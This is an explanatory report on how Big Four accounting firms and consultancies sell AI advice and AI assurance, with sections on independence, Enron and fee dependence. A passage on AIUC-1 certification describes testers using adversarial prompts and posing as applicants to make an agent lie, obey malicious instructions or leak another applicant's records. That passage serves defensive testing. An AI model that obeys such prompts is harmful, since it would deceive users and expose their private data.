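# How Accounting Firms and Management Consultancies Shape Corporate AI Risk Practice

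## What the firms sell: AI advice and AI assurance

Companies that use artificial intelligence often hire outside firms to help manage its risks, and accounting firms and management consultancies are among the largest sellers of that help. Some of it is advice, which is work a firm does for a company's managers to design, improve or run something, such as an AI policy or a model test. Some of it is assurance, in which an independent practitioner gives people other than the company's managers a conclusion on whether something meets stated criteria.

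The four largest accounting networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), sell both AI advice and AI assurance. Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey, BCG and Bain advise management, and technology consultancies such as Accenture also build and run systems. Neither kind issues audit opinions. The rise of AI has reopened an old dispute in financial auditing over whether one firm should sell a company both advice and assurance.

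### The firms and where their money comes from

Each of the Big Four is a network of legally separate national firms that share a name, methods and internal standards. Deloitte is the largest, with revenue of $74.5 billion in its 2026 fiscal year (Bramwell, *Deloitte Sees 5.7% Increase in Global Revenue During FY 2026*, 2026). PwC reported $60.2 billion in its annual review (*Transform Today, Build Tomorrow*, 2026), and EY reported $57 billion (Bacudo, *EY revenue hits USD $57 billion as AI demand surges*, 2026). KPMG closes its books later than the others, and its latest figure, announced in December 2025, is $39.8 billion (KPMG, 2025). No other accounting network is close to their size. Pickard, in *IAB World Survey 2026 key figures*, counted $307 billion in fees across 34 networks, and the Big Four earned about 72% of that.

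These firms became known for audit, but it now brings in only about a third of revenue at the three firms below. The figures are in billions of US dollars. KPMG's split comes from the trade site Going Concern's *KPMG reports $39.8 billion in revenue for 2025 with several asterisks*. EY's consulting figure includes EY-Parthenon, its strategy and transactions arm.

| Network and fiscal year | Total | Audit and assurance | Consulting, strategy and deals | Tax and legal |
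|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2026 | 60.2 | 20.5 | 25.8 | 13.8 |
| EY, 2026 | 57.0 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| KPMG, 2025 | 39.8 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 9.3 |

Deloitte earns a much larger share of its revenue from consulting. Pickard's survey, which uses the previous year's accounts, puts its advisory revenue at $43.7 billion, or roughly 62% of that year's total.

Consulting is outgrowing audit at some firms but not others. PwC's advisory revenue grew 4.2% and its assurance revenue only 0.7%, but most of that gap disappears (3.0% against 2.6%) once PwC adjusts for business units that moved between divisions or left. At KPMG, audit grew about twice as fast as advisory. The "assurance" column also overstates how much the firms earn from opinions, because PwC, for one, includes risk work and accounting advice in it. AI work is growing faster than any of these divisions. Bacudo reports that EY's revenue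 from AI services rose 49% in fiscal 2026.

Accenture, which began as the consulting arm of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, is about Deloitte's size, with revenue of roughly $70 billion in fiscal 2025. In a Business Wire release, it forecast growth of 3% to 4% in local currency for fiscal 2026. The strategy consultancies are far smaller, with McKinsey and BCG each taking in less than $20 billion in 2024.

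### How assurance differs from advice

Advice involves two parties, the firm and the managers who hire it. The managers choose the question and can set the report aside if they dislike the answer.

Assurance involves three parties: a company, an assurer and a user. For example, a lender might use an AI model to score applicants for personal loans. The bank that funds those loans wants to know whether the lender keeps the model under control, but it has no right to inspect the lender's controls itself. So the lender, as the company, makes a statement about how it controls the model, and an accounting firm, as the assurer, gathers evidence and writes a conclusion on that statement. The bank, as the user, relies on the conclusion. The lender normally pays the accounting firm, although the work is for the bank's benefit.

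Assurance requires criteria, the benchmarks against which the assurer judges the subject. Nobody can give an opinion on whether the lender's AI is "responsible" until someone defines the term. "Someone outside the development team approves each new version of the model before release" is a usable criterion, since two competent assurers examining the same records would probably agree on whether the lender met it. The approval is also a control, a procedure meant to prevent or detect a specified failure. Under professional standards, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. An opinion is only as demanding as its criteria, so if the lender's list requires a bias test but sets no limit on acceptable bias, the lender can receive a clean opinion while running a biased model.

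The assurer then collects evidence by inspecting records, interviewing staff, watching procedures and repeating some of them. How much it collects depends on the level of assurance. *Reasonable* assurance is high but not a guarantee, and requires enough work to support a positive opinion, for example that the lender's controls operated effectively in all material respects. For *limited* assurance the assurer does less, often relying mainly on interviews and analysis, and states its conclusion in the negative, saying that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the controls had failed. The two conclusions can sound alike to a lay reader, though the second may rest on much less work.

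American accountants call this work attestation when they do it under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They call a reasonable-assurance job an examination and a limited-assurance job a review. Outside the United States, many practitioners follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

What AI assurance establishes depends largely on whether the assurer examines the controls or the system. To give an opinion on controls, the assurer checks whether the lender followed its own procedures, such as running the bias test and having the right person approve the release. To test the system, a technical team runs applications through the model and measures its errors and its approval rates for different groups. A lender can have orderly paperwork for a bad model, or a good model that nobody has documented.

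An opinion also differs from a certificate. The assurer addresses an opinion to particular readers, describes the work behind it, and can qualify it ("except for...") or make it adverse. A certificate is closer to a pass mark and usually lists little more than the standard, the scope and the dates.

Buyers of AI services will encounter two types of SOC 2 report. In both, an accountant uses AICPA criteria to examine a service company's controls over security. The company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

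ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits the management system against the standard and comes back for periodic checks.

Finally, the user has to be able to trust the assurer, so the assurer must be independent, meaning free from interests or ties that would bias its judgement or appear to. One threat to independence is self-review, which arises when a firm assesses work it designed or helped to run. PwC's network-wide policy recognises this threat when a PwC firm provides assurance over the results of other services it has provided. If safeguards can't reduce the threat to an acceptable level, the firm has to turn down the work. Local law adds further limits, which vary by country.

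### The product lines

The Big Four were testing AI for clients before they had an assurance product to sell. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk drawing on Financial Times reporting, described all four as rushing to develop AI assurance. PwC's British firm was already checking some clients' tools, including for chatbot accuracy and signs of bias. The article also cites UK government research that found hundreds of British firms offering some form of AI assurance, many of which also develop AI.

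PwC's US firm launched Assurance for AI on 3 June 2025. The name covers "independent assurance and other related services" (PwC, 2025). Clients can get an independent view of their systems' integrity, robustness and fairness, and an assessment of their governance and controls. PwC also offers to evaluate how a client sources its data, assess the client's own monitoring and testing, help users explain a system's outputs, and compare the client's procedures with leading practice. Only some of these services would end in a formal opinion, and PwC doesn't list them separately.

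The Canadian firm followed on 17 June with nearly the same list, plus a check on AI security. PwC Canada (2025) described its wider AI Trust services, launched alongside Assurance for AI, as the culmination of services it offers to "both our advisory and audit clients".

PwC's British firm separated assurance from advice more clearly when it launched its version on 22 July. PwC UK (2025) wrote that its formal assurance service "complements, but is distinct from, our existing advisory services". The formal service differs partly in its standards and partly in its subject. PwC UK performs it under professional standards such as the IAASB's, and it covers an organisation's controls around its AI systems. The advisory services include testing and validating the systems themselves for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness, as well as assessments of governance frameworks, reviews of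 data sourcing and comparisons with leading practice.

Nearly everything that PwC's American firm lists under Assurance for AI also appears in PwC UK's list of advisory services, some of it almost word for word, which makes the labels look arbitrary. The American firm's wording does allow for this, because the brand also covers "related services". But an outsider who hears that a company has bought Assurance for AI can't tell from the name whether anyone issued an opinion. PwC UK distinguishes its advisory and assurance services by what they cover and which standards apply, but it sells both in a suite called Assurance for AI, which it staffs with multidisciplinary teams. Its announcement includes no rule on whether one client may buy both.

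KPMG's American firm added AI assurance to its AI Trust suite on 25 September 2025. The services listed in Bramwell (2025), *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, are easier to sort into advice and assurance than those of PwC's American firm. KPMG assesses models for risk, tests controls and runs statistical tests on the systems themselves. It validates models by checking their accuracy, assumptions and compliance with regulation. It also reviews AI-related system changes that could affect a client's financial reporting. Finally, it offers attestation, the only service on the list that KPMG describes as formal and independent assurance.

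The benchmarks KPMG names for that attestation are SOC, FedRAMP (the US government's programme for authorising cloud services), SWIFT (the interbank messaging network) and HITRUST (a security framework that began in healthcare), "and more". These deal largely with the security and reliability of information systems. An opinion against them could matter a great deal to the bank that funds the invented lender, but the bank couldn't learn from it whether the lender's model treats applicants fairly. KPMG's heads of audit and of advisory both promoted the launch. The suite runs on technology from Microsoft, ServiceNow and the AI security company Cranium.

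Deloitte is the most explicit about combining the two. On 12 August 2026, Deloitte (2026) announced an expansion of what it calls AI Controls and Assurance, "combining advisory and assurance services" from early exploration to full deployment. To support the pitch, it said that 74% of companies plan to deploy agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) within two years, but only 21% report a mature model for governing it. In Umesh (2026), *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*, Frank Milano, who leads Deloitte's American assurance business, described the service as assessing what clients' AI "actually does" and developing their governance. Deloitte will also help clients strengthen their own assurance functions. A firm can assess one client's AI and develop another's governance without conflict, but difficulty arises when it does both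 for the same client, and outsiders can't tell from the brand name whether it has.

EY reports governance as one part of a broad AI business. Its AI-related revenue grew 30% in fiscal 2025, and EY (2025) said the work ranged from company-wide transformations to AI governance frameworks. Because the growth figures cover all of this work, they are a poor guide to demand for governance, let alone for assurance. More than 15,000 people in EY's consulting and EY-Parthenon divisions, the advisory side of the firm, worked on clients' AI-led projects. EY also sells help with adopting other companies' AI. Bacudo counts 119 alliances and similar relationships, along with a $1 billion initiative with Microsoft to help clients adopt the technology.

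The firms without an audit business sell a similar range of advice. McKinsey works on AI through QuantumBlack, its AI arm, and helps clients set principles, assign responsibility and manage AI risk. BCG has a responsible-AI practice and a unit for building technology, BCG X. Accenture has a responsible-AI practice and also installs and operates clients' systems, so it can write a monitoring policy and then build the software to carry it out. Any of these firms can test a model and report frankly on it, but they don't sell an accountant's opinion, which comes with professional standards and duties to outside readers.

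### One lender's route from risk assessment to opinion

The hypothetical lender could buy most of these services. Suppose its model gives each applicant a score. Software approves applicants with high scores and rejects those with low scores, and a loan officer decides the rest. The lender's data scientists retrain the model every month.

It might start with a risk assessment, which any of these firms could carry out. The adviser lists the lender's AI systems, asks what could go wrong with each, and ranks them. The scoring model ranks highest because it could turn away people who would have repaid, treat some groups worse than others, or lose accuracy as the economy changes. The adviser will usually work from its own framework, a reusable list of principles, risk categories and controls, so the choice of adviser can affect which risks the assessment includes.

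Next the lender pays for controls. The adviser proposes that a team independent of the developers test every new version for accuracy and for differences in approval rates, that the chief risk officer approve the results before release, and that staff compare predicted with actual defaults each month. Accenture or a Big Four consulting team might then build software to record these steps. Everything so far is advice, and the lender's managers decide how much of it to adopt.

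The managers may also want to know how well the model works. A validation team, like those KPMG and PwC UK offer, runs past applications through it and finds that it approves women less often than men with similar repayment records. The team reports this to the managers who commissioned the work, and they might retrain the model, set a tighter limit or order more analysis. The funding bank learns of the problem only if the lender chooses to disclose it or the contract requires it to.

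When the bank asks for something independent, the lender hires an assurer to report on its controls from January to June. The lender will often buy a readiness assessment first, in which an adviser looks for gaps that an assurer would find. The lender and the assurer then agree on the criteria and the level of assurance, and the lender describes its controls in writing. The assurer examines all six monthly releases. The chief risk officer approved the test results before the new version went live in five of them, but the March approval came two days late.

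The assurer now has to decide how much the late approval in March matters. If other procedures would have caught a bad version in those two days, it may issue a clean opinion and list the late approval among its test results, as accountants do in a Type 2 SOC 2 report. If no other procedure would have kept an untested model from being used on applicants, it may qualify the opinion. Either way, the bank learns about the late approval. But it may not learn about the gap in approval rates between men and women, because the criteria required only that the lender test for such gaps, which it did.

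The lender could also seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which would help with customers who want a recognised standard and won't read a long report. The certification body would look at how the lender manages AI across the organisation, but it would not certify that any particular score was fair or accurate.

A Big Four firm could, in principle, sell the lender nearly all of this, from the first risk assessment to the opinion. If the same firm designed the approval rule in the autumn and reported on it the following summer, its assurance team would be judging whether its own colleagues had designed a sensible control, and the bank would be relying on that judgment. Using a different firm for the assurance work would remove that conflict, but that firm would have to learn the lender's systems from scratch, and the lender would pay for the time.

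## The case for accounting firms as AI assurers

In July 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada published a joint paper on why accountants should provide assurance over AI. In the accompanying press release, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), they called accountants "uniquely positioned" to help close a gap in public trust. Most of their arguments concern the rules accountants work under and their experience examining other kinds of systems, and few depend on accountants knowing much about AI.

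### The profession's arguments

Anyone can sell a service called an AI audit. The two bodies warn that some sellers, such as technology consultancies, may not follow the professional standards that bind accountants, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Those standards require an accountant to plan the work around the errors that would matter most to a reader and to collect enough evidence to support the conclusion. A bank comparing accountants' reports on two lenders can therefore expect both assurers to have met the same minimum standard, even if it knows neither firm.

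But the standards govern how an accountant gathers evidence and don't define a good AI system. The joint paper concedes that accountants lack suitable criteria for qualities such as fairness and explainability. Until those criteria are written, the company under examination will often help choose the ones used to judge it. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls this "scope negotiation" in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an AICPA feature on accountants as AI evaluators. The vendor first works out which risks it is trying to guard against, and those risks help determine the criteria.

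Accountants also have a duty of independence that comes with their licence. An accountant who softens a finding to please a client can lose the right to practise, which makes it easier to refuse. A data science firm may be just as honest, but it mainly risks its reputation. However, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, still finds problems with ethics and independence at the largest accounting firms. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), the FRC listed findings on ethical requirements at Deloitte and PwC, and told EY to keep monitoring its fixes for severe deficiencies, some of which involved the rotation rules that limit how long the same people can audit a client.

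The FRC's discovery of these problems supports another of the profession's arguments, that outsiders inspect its work. An accountant who knows that an outsider may read the file has a reason to do the work properly and document it. In the United States, accounting firms review one another's work under an AICPA programme. The SOC 2 market has quality problems too, and the Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA has given these reviewers guidance on spotting risks in SOC 2 work. Firms also had until 15 December 2025 to design and implement a system for managing the quality of their assurance work.

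Inspection results for financial audits are fairly good. The FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle, and at least 89% of those inspected at each Big Four firm needed no more than limited improvements. The figure was 50% at BDO, a smaller network. But these results are weak evidence of how well the same firms would assess an AI model, because the rules for auditing company accounts are old and detailed.

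A large accounting firm also has more to lose than most testers. If it signs an opinion negligently, the client can sue it, and in some cases so can an outside reader who relied on the opinion. That risk gives the firm a reason to test more thoroughly before signing, and a large firm has the money to pay damages if it doesn't. It can't shift the blame to software either. Mark Babington of the FRC told audit firms that they and the individuals responsible for each audit remain accountable for its quality when they use AI, according to The Accountant. However, contracts can weaken this argument considerably, because firms often cap damages and specify who may rely on a report. If the bank that funds the lender isn't among the named readers, the firm's liability may give it little protection.

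Large accounting networks also have wide geographic reach. KPMG (2026) reports that its network has more than 276,000 people in 138 countries and territories, so a multinational that uses one hiring model in thirty countries could have a single network examine it in all of them. The quality of the work would still depend on the local firm.

Accountants have also spent years examining the controls around other companies' software. Richard Jackson, who leads AI work in EY's assurance business, points out in *A new frontier* that SOC reports already cover how a company governs its technology development and whether its developers are competent. Much of this carries over to AI. An accountant can check that the lender's chief risk officer approved each version of the model from the approval records and release dates, without knowing how the model works.

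Accountants' experience is less suited to judging how well a model performs. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects engagements at companies that deploy AI to focus more on governance, and thinks testing of how a system functions is more likely at developers. If so, that experience will help accountants more at companies that use AI than at companies that build it.

The firms' advisory work is another argument for using them as assurers. A firm that has helped dozens of lenders set up monitoring will know where monitoring tends to fail, for example when a lender automates its monthly retraining and staff stop reading the test results. Its assurance team can check those places first. Bramwell reported that Rob Fisher, KPMG's vice chair of advisory, has promoted "an integrated AI readiness and assurance approach". Separating advice from assurance would sacrifice some of this knowledge, but if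 a firm were banned only from advising and assessing the same company, it could still learn from other clients and would lose only what it knows about that company's own systems. Studies of whether such knowledge improves or harms financial audits have had mixed results.

### The competence objection

An accountant can follow every standard, stay independent and still miss a fault because they don't know where to look. Suppose a lender tests its model each month by comparing predicted with actual defaults. An accountant could confirm that staff ran the test and signed the results without noticing that it covers only people who received loans. The lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected, so the test can't show whether the model is turning away those who would have repaid.

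AI systems also change, so evidence about them becomes outdated. The joint paper acknowledges this and suggests that assurers cover a period of time, as they do in a Type 2 SOC 2 report. That helps with the controls, but it is less useful for a model that the lender retrains after the period ends.

The firms' own mistakes with AI have made the objection harder to dismiss. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered an A$440,000 (about US$290,000) review of a welfare compliance system to the Australian government. The review cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After a university researcher pointed out the errors, Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said the recommendations had not changed.

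In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on customer experience and agentic AI that it had published the previous October. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had disputed its descriptions of how they used AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026). GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, checked the report's 45 citations and judged that only five accurately pointed to real sources, 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

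GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* compared the 33 traceable sources in KPMG's report with the claims they were cited for and found that 14 didn't support them. KPMG cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, and it cited a source about a Dutch telecoms company in which the "agents" were people. GPTZero has a commercial interest because it sells detection software, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) treats the extent of AI use in the report as unconfirmed, but readers can check whether a press release mentions AI without any such software.

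EY withdrew a report on loyalty programmes after apparent fabrications were found in its footnotes. A month later, in July, PwC's Middle East business was found to have published reports with made-up sources, including one web address ending in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). The reports were meant to attract consulting work (The Irish Times, *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations*, 2026). All of the Big Four firms had now had a case of this kind.

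None of these documents was an assurance opinion. KPMG's and PwC's were promotional, and firms review marketing far less closely than an audit file. A bad footnote is also poor evidence about whether a firm can test a credit model. The failures are more damaging as evidence about controls, because KPMG says it already expected staff to validate AI content and check it against independent sources, which should have caught its errors. An assurer would call this a control that looked adequate on paper but failed in operation, and KPMG is paid partly to find such failures at other companies.

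### How closely the firms watch their own audit tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British audit firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) approve and monitor the automated tools they use in audits. The tools ranged from ordinary data analytics to machine learning that picks out unusual transactions. All six firms tested their centrally approved tools before release, although some older tools had never been through the formal process.

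The firms did much less afterwards. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored tools at all mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically to manage licences, and only one reported usage against targets. The firms accepted that AI brought risks their approval processes might miss and were planning changes.

The FRC gathered most of this evidence in 2024 and found that the firms had since begun to modernise their oversight. Its findings cover automated tools in general, so they don't establish that AI made any audit worse. KPMG UK responded, in a news story carried by CAalley, that measuring the effect is a "subjective matter" and that the firm carefully monitors adoption. The effect is indeed hard to measure, because it is hard to separate from the skill of the people using the tool. But a team can use a poor tool on every audit, so adoption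 figures don't show whether the tool works well. A firm could learn more by planting known errors in old audit files and comparing how many its teams catch with and without the tool.

In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it called the first guidance from any audit regulator on using these types of AI in audits. The guidance covers three risks: a tool may produce deficient output, auditors may misuse the output, and the method may breach auditing standards. The suggested safeguards include staff training and human review.

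By July some firms were using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write audit documentation, though FRC inspectors had seen only limited use in the audits they examined. The FRC plans another review, this time of how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI in their audits.

### Pairing accountants with technical testers

The profession responds to the competence objection by arguing that accountants don't have to do the technical work alone. Financial auditors already rely on specialists, such as actuaries for pension liabilities. Jackson describes a "two-in-the-box mentality", in which an auditor and an IT professional assess the risks together and tailor the tests to them. According to the joint paper, some teams are likely to need data scientists or AI engineers. At the lender, a data scientist would probably notice that the default test leaves out rejected applicants.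 The accountant would then ask what the lender had done about it and decide whether the bank needed to know.

This is a good answer as long as the accountant knows enough to question the specialist. A partner who can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one will sign off on whatever the specialist concludes. The answer also makes accountants look less "uniquely positioned", since a testing laboratory could hire an accountant just as easily, although it would still lack the licence and the inspections that go with it.

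In October 2026 the AICPA launched a version of this pairing with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

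The SOC 2 half is ordinary work for accountants. A licensed firm examines the supplier's controls over matters such as who can access customers' data and who approves software changes. The AICPA is taking comments on a proposed update to the criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

The AIUC-1 half examines the agent itself. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. These include prompts designed to make it state falsehoods or obey malicious instructions. Testing continues at least quarterly after certification, according to Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company with a certified product. The other auditors Sensiba lists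 are Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, and none of the Big Four is included. Several of the listed auditors are accounting firms, so one firm could be qualified to perform both halves.

Suppose the lender buys a customer service agent that answers applicants' questions. The SOC 2 accountant would check that the supplier restricts access to applicants' records. The AIUC-1 testers would pose as applicants and try to get the agent to reveal another applicant's records. If the supplier replaced the language model in May, the accountant could check whether the right person had approved the change, and the testers could find out in their next round whether the agent had become easier to manipulate. The combination is better than a SOC 2 report alone because each check covers a weakness in the other.

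There are still gaps. With quarterly tests, an agent that gets worse the day after one round can stay that way for up to three months. The supplier's SOC 2 report largely excludes how the lender uses the agent, including what staff do when it gives a wrong answer. The scoring model isn't an agent, so the bank would learn nothing from the chatbot's certificate about who gets a loan.

The number of tests can also give a false sense of precision. In August 2026, KPMG became the first Big Four firm to earn an AIUC-1 certificate, for an internal agent that interviews staff to collect their expertise. KPMG announced that the agent had undergone more than 900 technical tests but didn't say how many it passed. If the tests were a random sample of what the agent would meet in use, even one that passed 900 out of 900 could have a true failure rate as high as about one in 300, at 95% confidence. At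 that rate, an agent handling 3,000 conversations a day would fail about ten times a day. Real attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so the rate under attack could be higher. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but doesn't eliminate risk.

AIUC has conflicting incentives. It sells insurance for agents, so it could lose money if it certifies bad ones, but it also earns money from certification and has reason to keep suppliers coming back. KPMG could also face a conflict of interest. It has joined the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1, and AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, has spoken of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If that led KPMG to audit other companies' agents, it would be judging them against a standard it had helped to shape, while its advisory staff could be selling help with meeting that standard.

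## The case for separating AI advice from AI assurance

The argument for separation is that even a skilled assurer may go easy on a company if a bad finding would cost the assurer money or embarrass its colleagues. A narrow rule would stop a firm from advising a company on its AI and then giving assurance on the same AI, while a broad rule would stop any firm that gives assurance from selling AI advice to anyone. The usual example for both rules is Enron, whose auditor was also its consultant.

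### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal audit work, which helps a company's own managers check its controls. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit", and its audit committee found it reassuring.

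Some of Andersen's advice concerned the deals that helped bring Enron down. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran investment partnerships called LJM that did business with Enron and helped it keep losses and debts off its books. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and a related entity called Chewco. It billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, four entities meant to protect Enron if its investments lost value. Enron had backed the Raptors with its own stock, so it was largely insuring itself.

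Andersen had recommended the method Enron used to account for the Raptors. In 2001 Andersen decided that this method broke accounting rules, and the correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. After Enron disclosed this and other problems in October, investors sold their shares, a planned merger failed and rating agencies downgraded the company. Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center at Wayne State University's law school, and 28,000 people at Andersen lost their jobs. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron affair. The firm gave up its American licences, as The Washington Times recounts, and the Supreme Court overturned the verdict too late to save the firm.

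Andersen's partners knew Enron was a risky client, and the firm's internal analyses for 1999 and 2000 put it in the "Maximum" risk category. In February 1999, the lead partner on the account, David Duncan, briefed the board's audit committee on Enron's accounting. He had written in his notes, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits." Andersen didn't ask Enron to change anything, and no director objected.

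In its defence, Andersen (2002) admitted one error of judgement in the treatment of one partnership and accused Enron of withholding information about another. It blamed the collapse on bad business decisions by Enron's executives and board. It also dismissed an investigation by a committee of that board as "nothing more than a self-review". Critics said something similar about Andersen's audits.

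However, consulting may not have been the cause. Without it, Enron would still have been paying Andersen about $25 million a year for the audit, and Duncan would still have had a strong reason to keep the client happy. Consulting roughly doubled Andersen's fees, but nobody can tell from this one case whether Andersen would have been stricter if its fees had been half as large.

Enron is better evidence about self-review. The Raptor work brought in little money by Andersen's standards, but it meant Andersen was auditing accounts based partly on its own advice. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because auditors often tell clients whether an accounting method is acceptable, and a firm that sold no consulting might have approved the Raptors too.

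### Self-review and familiarity

The economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, *Measuring Audit Quality*). The objection to accountants' competence is mostly about discovery, while conflicts of interest mostly threaten reporting, though they can also stop an assurer from looking. Conflicts can bias an assurer's judgement in four main ways: self-review, familiarity, dependence on fees and a stake in the product under review.

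As an example of self-review, suppose an accounting firm designed the hypothetical lender's default test, which leaves out rejected applicants, and the firm's assurance team later examines the lender's controls. Reporting the omission would embarrass the team's colleagues and give the lender grounds to ask for a refund. The team may also miss the omission, because its members probably learned from the same framework as the designers and are likely to think the test is complete too.

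Familiarity with a client can bias an assurer even if the assurer designed none of what it is checking. An accountant who has watched the lender's chief risk officer handle five releases properly may check the sixth less carefully. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI auditing can learn from other fields, cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. It also cites a study in which credit rating teams were less accurate after dealing with clients directly.

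Separating advice from assurance helps here because an adviser may have spent months in the lender's offices before the assurance work begins. But an assurer who returns every year will become familiar with the client anyway. Rotating assurers regularly would limit that familiarity, although it would also discard what they have learned. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on compulsory rotation as mixed.

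### Fee dependence

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard economic account of fee dependence. An auditor spends heavily in its first year learning how a client works, and the client would have to bear some of that cost again if it switched auditors. The auditor can therefore charge more than the work costs it in later years. It would lose those future profits if the client left, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave.

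But the auditor has other clients, and some of them may leave if it is caught being lenient with one. The risk of losing their business gives the auditor a reason to be strict. DeAngelo concluded that large firms should be more independent than small ones, because they have more business to lose and depend less on any one client.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *B* be the value of the fees a firm keeps by softening a finding, *p* the chance that someone discovers what it did, and *L* the loss if they do. The firm gains by softening when

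*B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose the lender's business would bring the firm $3 million in future profit, and discovery would cost the firm $40 million in damages and lost clients. The break-even chance of discovery is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. If the firm thinks the chance is lower than that, it expects to profit by softening its findings.

Suppose $1 million of the $3 million comes from assurance and $2 million from advice. If the firm sold the lender only assurance, the break-even chance of discovery would fall to 2.5%. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $2 million. A firm that sells only assurance would lose money by softening, because it would be protecting only $1 million, while a firm that sells both would come out $1 million ahead. Separation reduces the cases in which dishonesty is profitable, but some remain as long as the lender pays for the assurance.

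The numbers are invented, and few partners would consciously make this calculation. But two features of AI assurance make the result more worrying. The chance of discovery may be low, because an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses a loan rarely learns that someone with the same record got one. By contrast, false accounts become harder to hide once a company runs out of cash. The firm's loss may also be small if its contract limits its liability.

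A firm's size may be less reassuring than DeAngelo's argument implies, because a local office or partner makes many of the decisions. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined American companies audited by the five largest firms. Each firm's biggest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the combined sales of all the companies that firm audited, but within a single office, the average client accounted for about 8% of the office's total. An office that loses one large client may have to cut staff and partners' pay, even if the loss has little effect on the global network.

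Yet Reynolds and Francis found no sign that offices favoured their larger clients. If anything, the offices were stricter with them and more likely to warn that a struggling one might fail, probably because a mistake at a large client costs more. Reynolds and Francis point out that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual revenue of any of the five firms. They studied client size, not consulting, so their result doesn't settle whether selling advice weakens audits, but it does count against the idea that dependence on fees always makes an auditor lenient.

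The threat of a large loss doesn't always deter firms either. Andersen had a worldwide client base at stake and lost all of it. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that Enron's fees had made the firm less vigilant, according to CFO magazine.

### A stake in the model under review

The last route matters more for AI now than it did for auditing at the time of Enron. Many companies build their AI systems on a few general-purpose models, and the firms that might assess those systems also help sell the models. Such a firm has a stake in the model even if it has never advised the company using it.

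KPMG has several such ties. In May 2026 Anthropic announced an alliance under which KPMG is building Claude, Anthropic's model, into Digital Gateway, the platform KPMG's staff and clients use for tax and other work. Anthropic also named KPMG a preferred partner for private equity, and the two will develop Claude-based products for companies owned by private equity funds. Anthropic did not disclose the financial terms. *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the deal isn't exclusive and that KPMG's alliances with Microsoft and Google continue.

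KPMG joined the top tier of OpenAI's partner network in July. *KPMG and OpenAI bet the future of software is 'headless'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already hired KPMG to build an internal platform for managing its supply chain, and that the two companies are now selling that type of system to others. OpenAI is therefore both KPMG's client and its sales partner.

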